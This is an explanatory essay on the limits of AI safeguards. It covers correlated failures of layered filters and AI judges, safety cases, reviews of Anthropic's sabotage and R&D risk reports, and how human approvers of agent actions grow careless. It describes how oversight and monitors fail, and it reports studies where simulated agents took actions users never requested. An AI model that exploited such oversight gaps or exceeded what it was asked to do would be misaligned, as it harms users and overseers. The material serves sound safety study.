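Passing random tests doesn't show that a filter will stop an attacker. Suppose one request in a million gets past the filter. A tester who tries 3,000 random requests will almost certainly find no flaw. An attacker searches for a request that works and can then reuse it, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100 percent. A long search by skilled testers, such as the 1,736 hours spent attacking Anthropic's newer classifiers, is better evidence than random requests, but no formula converts those hours into a failure rate.

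Aircraft makers solve the problem of rare failures by examining the design as well as testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this work makes them 95 percent confident that no fault remains, a system that has run for n hours without a failure will probably run for another 10n hours without one. If a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to begin, and each year of safe operation supports the next. But this confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

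### When layers fail together

Designers often add a second safeguard in case the first fails. If each fails 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent, of the time.

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a single shared cause, such as a power cut. That cause makes both layers fail 0.1 percent of the time. Each layer also fails for its own reasons 0.9 percent of the time, and these failures coincide about 0.008 percent of the time (0.009²). The total is about 0.11 percent, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. The table shows how the total changes with the fraction of failures that have the shared cause, assuming that this cause defeats every layer.

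| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

With a 10 percent share, a third layer of the same kind brings almost no benefit. Removing the common cause would help far more.

Designers can look for common causes of failure by testing the layers together. In 30,000 cases that both layers should stop, independent layers would fail together about three times, while layers that share a tenth of their failures would do so about 32 times. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no feasible test can confirm independence at the failure rates that aircraft need. They see little reason to assume it either, because some situations are hard for every layer. For example, a car with a human driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian under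 a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set had included such a case.

A common cause can also be very simple. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a software setting that disabled two safeguards for eleven months. The setting, meant for internal use, turned off the filter on conversations with about 50,000 contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors. It also turned off the logging that would have let staff notice dangerous requests afterwards. Anthropic discovered the gap in April 2026 and had a model search the old conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that Anthropic's own teams and testers could not account for, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that similar gaps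 were more likely than it had thought.

### Locks made from similar AI models

Many locks use one AI model to check another, as with the judge in a gate or the classifier in a filter. If the two models share a blind spot, it can cause both to fail at once.

Several studies have measured how often models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

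*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, though those figures come from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the gap between the models and people is still large.

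Better models may still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincided more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Adding a second model from another company should therefore help somewhat, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

A few lines of arithmetic show what this could mean for a lock. If two judges each miss a fraction p of harmful actions and their misses have correlation r, both miss

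p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 1 percent and r at 0.2, both judges miss about 0.21 percent. With r at 0.77, they both miss 0.77 percent, so the second judge catches less than a quarter of what the first lets through. Spotting a harmful action is different from answering exam questions or forecasting events, so developers would have to measure r for their own lock. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a method. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer. Even very different models can all give the same plausible wrong answer, so the researchers compare this count with the number they would expect from each model's error rate and from how often other models' wrong answers to that question agree.

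Layers that work in different ways are better, as Anthropic found when it combined a probe with a classifier. A fixed spending limit and an AI judge should have even less in common than a probe and a classifier do.

### Safety cases

Designers still have to show that test results and failure rates justify relying on the system. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method, which six British industries use, to catastrophic risks from AI.

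A case has a main claim, for example that the chance of a catastrophe during a certain period is below 0.1 percent. The argument divides this into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence, such as a test result or a formal proof. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument:

- **Inability.** The system could not cause the harm even without restrictions. Testers choose tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to manage, train the system to do its best at them, and find that it still fails.
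- **Control.** The system might be capable of the harm, but safeguards prevent it. Testers try as hard as they can to cause the harm with the safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause the harm but consistently behaves well, including in situations that nobody tested.
- **Deference.** AI advisers at least as reliable as human experts judge that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the later kinds of argument as AI systems become more capable. Safety locks mainly support control arguments. The researchers rated sixteen example arguments and gave none of them top marks for all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

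Consider a fictional AI system that drafts drug doses for adults at one hospital. The lock is ordinary software that calculates a maximum dose from the patient's weight and withholds any draft above it. A pharmacist then works out the dose by hand. The developers want to claim that over the next year, at most one draft in 100,000 will lead to a dangerous overdose. Their case might look like this:

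| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts a dangerous dose at most 0.1% of the time | No dangerous drafts for 3,000 randomly chosen past patients | A new drug, different patients or an updated model |
| The lock misses at most 1% of dangerous drafts | It blocked all 300 in a test | The AI's real errors differ from those in the test |
| The AI and the lock do not fail for the same reason | A review of every source of data they use | Both read the same wrong weight |
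| No draft can reach a patient without passing the lock | Engineers inspect the software and cut its connections on purpose | Staff add a shortcut for emergencies |
| The hospital will notice if any of this stops being true | Pharmacists review blocked drafts every week | Nobody has time for the reviews |

Multiplying the limits in the first two claims gives 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Each limit has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the developers can be about 90 percent confident that both hold.

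The multiplication is valid only if the third claim also holds. Suppose one record in 10,000 gives a patient's weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms. The software then treats a 70-kilogram patient as weighing 154 kilograms. The AI drafts more than twice the right dose, and the lock allows it because its maximum is too high by the same factor. That error alone could cause ten overdoses in 100,000 drafts, ten times the limit in the main claim. Connecting the lock directly to the ward's scales would remove this common cause.

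A safety case can address a danger, such as confusing pounds with kilograms, only if someone has thought of it. Clymer and colleagues cite Leveson's criticism that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice the omissions. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, proposed "risk cases" that concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both a safety case and a risk case, with independent experts writing the risk case, so that the AI system is in effect on trial. They also recommend withdrawing approval as soon as new evidence undermines the safety case.

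### What reviewers found in real risk reports

Anthropic has published several reports that resemble safety cases. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has reviewed some of them. The first report argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

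Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes numbered claims, including that tests found no consistent, dangerous goals in the model and that the model was unable to undermine those tests. The first claim would be weak without the second. In March 2026, METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic report, from February, which argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. The review explains that the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the models already did so well on the relevant tests that their scores no longer showed much. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had answered no,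 up to 17 percent of their colleagues might have answered yes.

In May 2026 METR listed further problems. The questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

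In its August report, Anthropic corrected the risk rating from its February report, which did not account for the contractors' conversations, where the filters were off. The Next Web notes that Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. Testing the filters would not have revealed this error, because they were not running in those conversations.

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the August report, which is a small step towards an argument from deference. The review took 24 minutes, and the model began by declaring a conflict of interest. It said one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and pointed out that some test questions had leaked into the training data. Leaked questions make good results weaker evidence, since the tested model may have learned the answers. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them.

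Outside reviewers depend on what the company lets them publish. According to the public version of the August report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference mattered because it was relevant to one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed that threshold.

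To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the missing evidence was important. Readers therefore get the claim and a respected reviewer's opinion of it, but cannot check the argument themselves.

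METR has also tried an approach closer to a risk case, in which an outsider writes the assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

### Relying on the AI part as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently give a trained AI system the level of assurance that aircraft parts have. They recommend designing the whole system so that its safety depends on the AI as little as possible. Simple guards should overrule the AI when necessary, as the fallback controller does in the Simplex architecture.

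A clear example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. An AI system can fly it while conventional navigation equipment checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it reaches the boundary. The safety case then doesn't need to include any claims about the AI.

A self-driving car is harder to guard in this way, because the guard has to detect where people are, and that usually takes AI. Several sensors do not solve the problem by themselves. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and laser scanners. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software kept changing its classification of the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path.

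For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several levels of protection, as in a nuclear power station. The station's normal control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it goes outside those limits. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard. The second system is useful because it makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent. In a car, a simple emergency brake could be the last level, and an AI safety system could make sudden braking rare. Engineers could also build separate guards for motorways and traffic jams, since each guard would have fewer situations to handle.

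This argument rests on engineering experience, not on an experiment comparing the two approaches. It is strongest where a simple guard can recognise the danger. A filter against dangerous biology advice, however, has to understand language, so its designers must trust some AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are necessary and that careful training and testing can justify some trust in AI parts. They object when people call a risk existential, which would require more rigour than aircraft software does, but offer only ordinary tests and simulated attacks as evidence of safety.

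They also suggest monitoring events less serious than accidents, which are too rare to learn from quickly. A self-driving car might have a rule to stay at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks the rule, its sensors may be dirty. If every car does, the design or its safety case is probably wrong.

### Safety of the whole system

All this concerns how often parts fail, but accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, a view Dobbe applies to AI. A lift that often breaks down but always stops safely is unreliable but safe. The opposite happened in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the car's system was not designed to detect a lorry crossing its path. More reliable parts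 would not have given it that ability.

Leveson therefore starts from hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to an accident in the worst conditions. The system includes the people and organisations around the machine, as it did with the Therac-25. Designers turn each hazard into a constraint and assign someone to enforce it. For the Tesla, a constraint might be that Autopilot works only on roads without crossing traffic. The company could enforce this in software, and a regulator could check that it does.

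She also doubts that probabilities are the best way to describe risk. In the fictional hospital, for example, the figure of one in 100,000 looks precise, but it leaves out any hazard the developers have not thought of, and they cannot calculate how likely such a hazard is. Failure rates are still useful for comparing two versions of a filter or deciding whether a second layer is worth adding, but they are misleading when treated as the risk of the whole system.

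### What functional-safety standards require

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems such as interlocks and emergency brakes. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Fearnley and Habli (2025) note in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the standard treats safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and that complying with such standards often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement that differs between industries.

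IEC 61508 has four levels of strictness. For a protective system in constant use, the lowest level allows a dangerous failure rate of up to one in 100,000 hours, and the highest up to one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, testing alone could show that a system meets the lowest level after 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which 100 machines would complete in about four months. Showing the same for the highest level would take 100 machines over 340 years, so engineers have to rely on how they designed and built the system.

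AI does not fit these rules well. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, says that safety arguments have traditionally depended on proving that a system's behaviour is predictable and always safe. Developers build AI with very different methods from those the standards recommend, so they need other arguments. The guidance proposes ten areas these arguments should cover, including data, security, human factors and maintenance, but warns that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

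The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* in 2024. It covers three situations: AI inside a protective system, a conventional protective system that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design protective systems. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, which a three-part successor is meant to add. ISO and IEC registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024, and the part with examples was still a draft in April 2026, when a round of comments on it closed.

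A conventional lock around an AI system is the easiest arrangement to justify under the existing rules, because engineers can apply IEC 61508 to the lock. A manufacturer that puts AI inside the lock has to persuade the regulator with its own safety case.

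## How people behave once a safeguard is in place

In the fictional hospital, a pharmacist makes the last check on each drug dose. Many real locks also end with a person, who approves an agent's action, reads the scan that the software passed on, or presses the stop button. Such a lock is only as good as that person's attention and judgement, and working with a machine can weaken both.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) reports that accident investigators saw this bias when airlines introduced autopilots. Some pilots accepted whatever the autopilot did, and others failed to act because it had not told them to. Complacency is the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. A pharmacist with automation bias reads an excessive dose and assumes that the software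 has a reason for it, while a complacent pharmacist misses the dose because they have stopped checking.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people make poor backups for machines. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes both tasks harder.

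Watching an automated system is hard because little happens. Sellen and Horvitz cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over is hard because it requires skill, and skill fades without practice. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level of output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting the target in both directions. After years of automatic operation, the experienced operator may perform more like the beginner. The person also needs time to switch from watching to controlling, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out, and an emergency may not allow it.

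The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had a human driver as its last safeguard. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) reports that police called the crash "entirely avoidable" if the driver had relied less on the system and watched the road. By Bainbridge's argument, the company shares the blame because it made safety depend on a task that people do badly.

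### How people approve an agent's actions

Users of AI agents are in a similar position when they approve one request after another. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

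Auto mode, the gate that can replace these approvals, missed 116 of the same commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the gate's. Having a person review every command the gate let through would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers were working on a practice project, so they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. It had said earlier that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. But few people seem to review that carefully for long, and many stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

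*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some requests don't show enough for users to judge them. For instance, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains.

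Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did so, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review does not make up for approving actions carelessly, because an action can do damage that never shows up in the code, such as exposing a password.

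In a survey of developers, 70 percent of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. The survey relied on developers' own accounts, and its sample was not representative.

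A long run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns. This matters if a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a feedback loop that could follow. Tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer trains the next version on those approvals, that version learns to write such plans, and users then examine them even less.

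Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on earlier research and do not test the loop themselves. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. Anthropic's test supports their claim about fatigue within a session, but the best evidence on whether people lose skill over months comes from medicine.

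### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors' unaided performance declined after four Polish centres introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

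The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so some of the fall could be due to the season or to a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI.

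Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
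|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The Norwegian study followed the same doctors for longer, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, its results fit anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise in the odds of finding a growth. The Polish results fit a fall of between 11 and 47 percent. Both are consistent with a modest loss of skill. The software also had no measurable benefit for Norway's experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it.

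Losing a skill is dangerous when a safety lock depends on it. For example, if software that reads scans passes its hardest cases to a doctor, the doctor must still be able to read them. By contrast, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is acceptable for people to become slower at mental arithmetic because calculators are so reliable.

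### When a reviewer makes the results worse

Even an attentive, skilled person can make a good system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a small effect. Working together helped when the people on their own were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

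A reviewer can catch some of an AI system's errors and still make the overall results worse. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 cases right. The reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 errors but also overrules it in 9 cases where it was right. Together they get 85 cases right, 5 fewer than the system would have gotten alone.

A later analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks, so the data may contain errors. But the pattern matches that of the earlier analysis, and the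 two share almost no studies.

These experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, while a lock is meant to prevent rare, costly errors. If each of the 4 errors the reviewer corrected would have cost $10,000 and each of the 9 new ones costs $100, the review saves $39,100. A reviewer who can only stop an action is also less risky than one who can substitute another, because a needless stop leaves the system in its safe state.

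*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments that split tasks this way may have differed in other ways too, so this is only a hint about how to design the work.

### Making people decide first

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A doctor who has already written "no fracture" has to notice that the software disagrees, whereas one who sees the software's answer first may accept it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that make people think before accepting advice, and found that they reduced overreliance significantly compared with explaining the AI's recommendation.

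The study also found that people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the ones that protect people least. The designs in the study were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help less than others. Deciding first also takes time, so it suits a doctor reading a scan better than a programmer who faces hundreds of small requests a day.

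### Fewer and weightier requests

Designers can instead ask for approval less often, and about things that matter more. Running an agent in a sandbox cut the number of approval requests in Claude Code by 84 percent, according to Anthropic figures in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Designers can also ask users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests. They are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

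Asking users for approval less often does not help by itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, an AI judge allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

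| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI judge, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed each action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Some participants in the third group joined after random assignment had ended, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

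All three groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6 percent. Yan's participants saw few requests, each in plain language, and had reason to refuse more than a third of the actions. The studies are too different for a fair comparison, but clear descriptions probably help. Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspected a list of an agent's changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review.

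### Reliance drills

To find out whether a reviewer is still paying attention, an organisation can plant errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill. They define overreliance as following an AI system's advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, so a drill should use errors that the person could have caught. Suppose doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. A drill would go as follows:

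1. The investigators choose an error that is serious but not obvious, such as a wrong instruction about a medicine.
2. They make sure that they can stop the email before it reaches the patient, and avoid running the drill during an emergency.
3. They put the error into a draft without telling the doctor.
4. If the doctor approves the draft, they stop it and explain what happened. They also check that the drill has not caused any harm.
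5. A doctor who keeps missing errors gets a warning at first and training later. If many doctors miss them, the hospital redesigns the work or stops using the software.

Many companies already test their staff with fake scam emails, and flight instructors routinely introduce faults in simulators. Similar drills for AI are still a proposal, and Hunter and colleagues do not report testing whether they make people more careful. Anthropic's experiment used the same method, but only to measure how often people fail.

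A few planted errors show little about how reliable one reviewer is. Someone who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to about 14 percent of errors. Planting many more would take up the reviewer's time and might make the test unrealistic, since people look harder when errors are common. Staff may also become anxious, start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. Where a planted error could be catastrophic, as in the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a separate training environment.

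Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or a different task. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which directly addresses Bainbridge's point about practice. HFES's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, guidance from a professional society for human factors, advises developers to test people and AI together and to provide a safe fallback state.

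### The argument that safety measures backfire

People may also respond to a lock by giving the system more power. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could for this reason make an eventual disaster worse. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not save her, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her fall now. Their argument has four premises:

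1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

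Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not make AI safer. They treat it as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments does not make them more dangerous over time.

Suppose a failure does 10 units of harm in a system's first year, 20 in its second and so on, as the system becomes more powerful. Without a lock, the system fails in year 2 and does 20 units of harm, but a lock that delays the failure until year 10 raises the harm to 100 units.

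Some people would reject the first premise. If the lock left only a 10 percent chance of a failure in year 10 and none afterwards, the expected harm would be 10 units, half of what it would be without the lock. In this example, the lock is worth having whenever that chance is below 20 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because preventing all harm takes much more precision than causing some. They also expect that even if safety kept pace with danger on average, chance fluctuations would eventually put danger ahead.

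The second premise is the weakest because it leaves out every failure after the first. If people repair the unlocked system after each failure and keep using it, it may fail again in years 4, 6, 8 and 10. The total harm by then is 20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100, or 300 units, compared with 100 with the lock. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right if nothing can save the town or the city. They reply that for AI the later disasters may not be certain, and that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

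Their argument therefore depends on people learning enough from a small early disaster to prevent the larger ones. The Therac-25 is a discouraging precedent, since five more overdoses followed the first.

The second premise also fails for locks that both prevent and limit damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the cliff could be a good idea, because a falling climber can grab them. A payment limit similarly caps the loss from each payment, even if the agent becomes more capable. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures could contain a final catastrophe, because the measures depend on the same fallible people and some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Their doubts are a reason to expect less of these locks as systems grow more powerful, but do not show that the locks make things worse.

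Everyday use gives the third premise some support, even without assuming anything about catastrophes. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets people leave an agent working for hours. If a lock makes each action ten times safer but people then let the agent take 20 times as many actions, they should expect twice as many accidents. Anthropic did find serious unintended harm in a smaller share of sessions with auto mode (2.4 percent) than with manual approval (6.3 percent), but it looked only at sessions its monitoring had already flagged. It also counted harm per session, so to find out whether the lock has reduced total harm, it would need to know how much more work people now give the agent.
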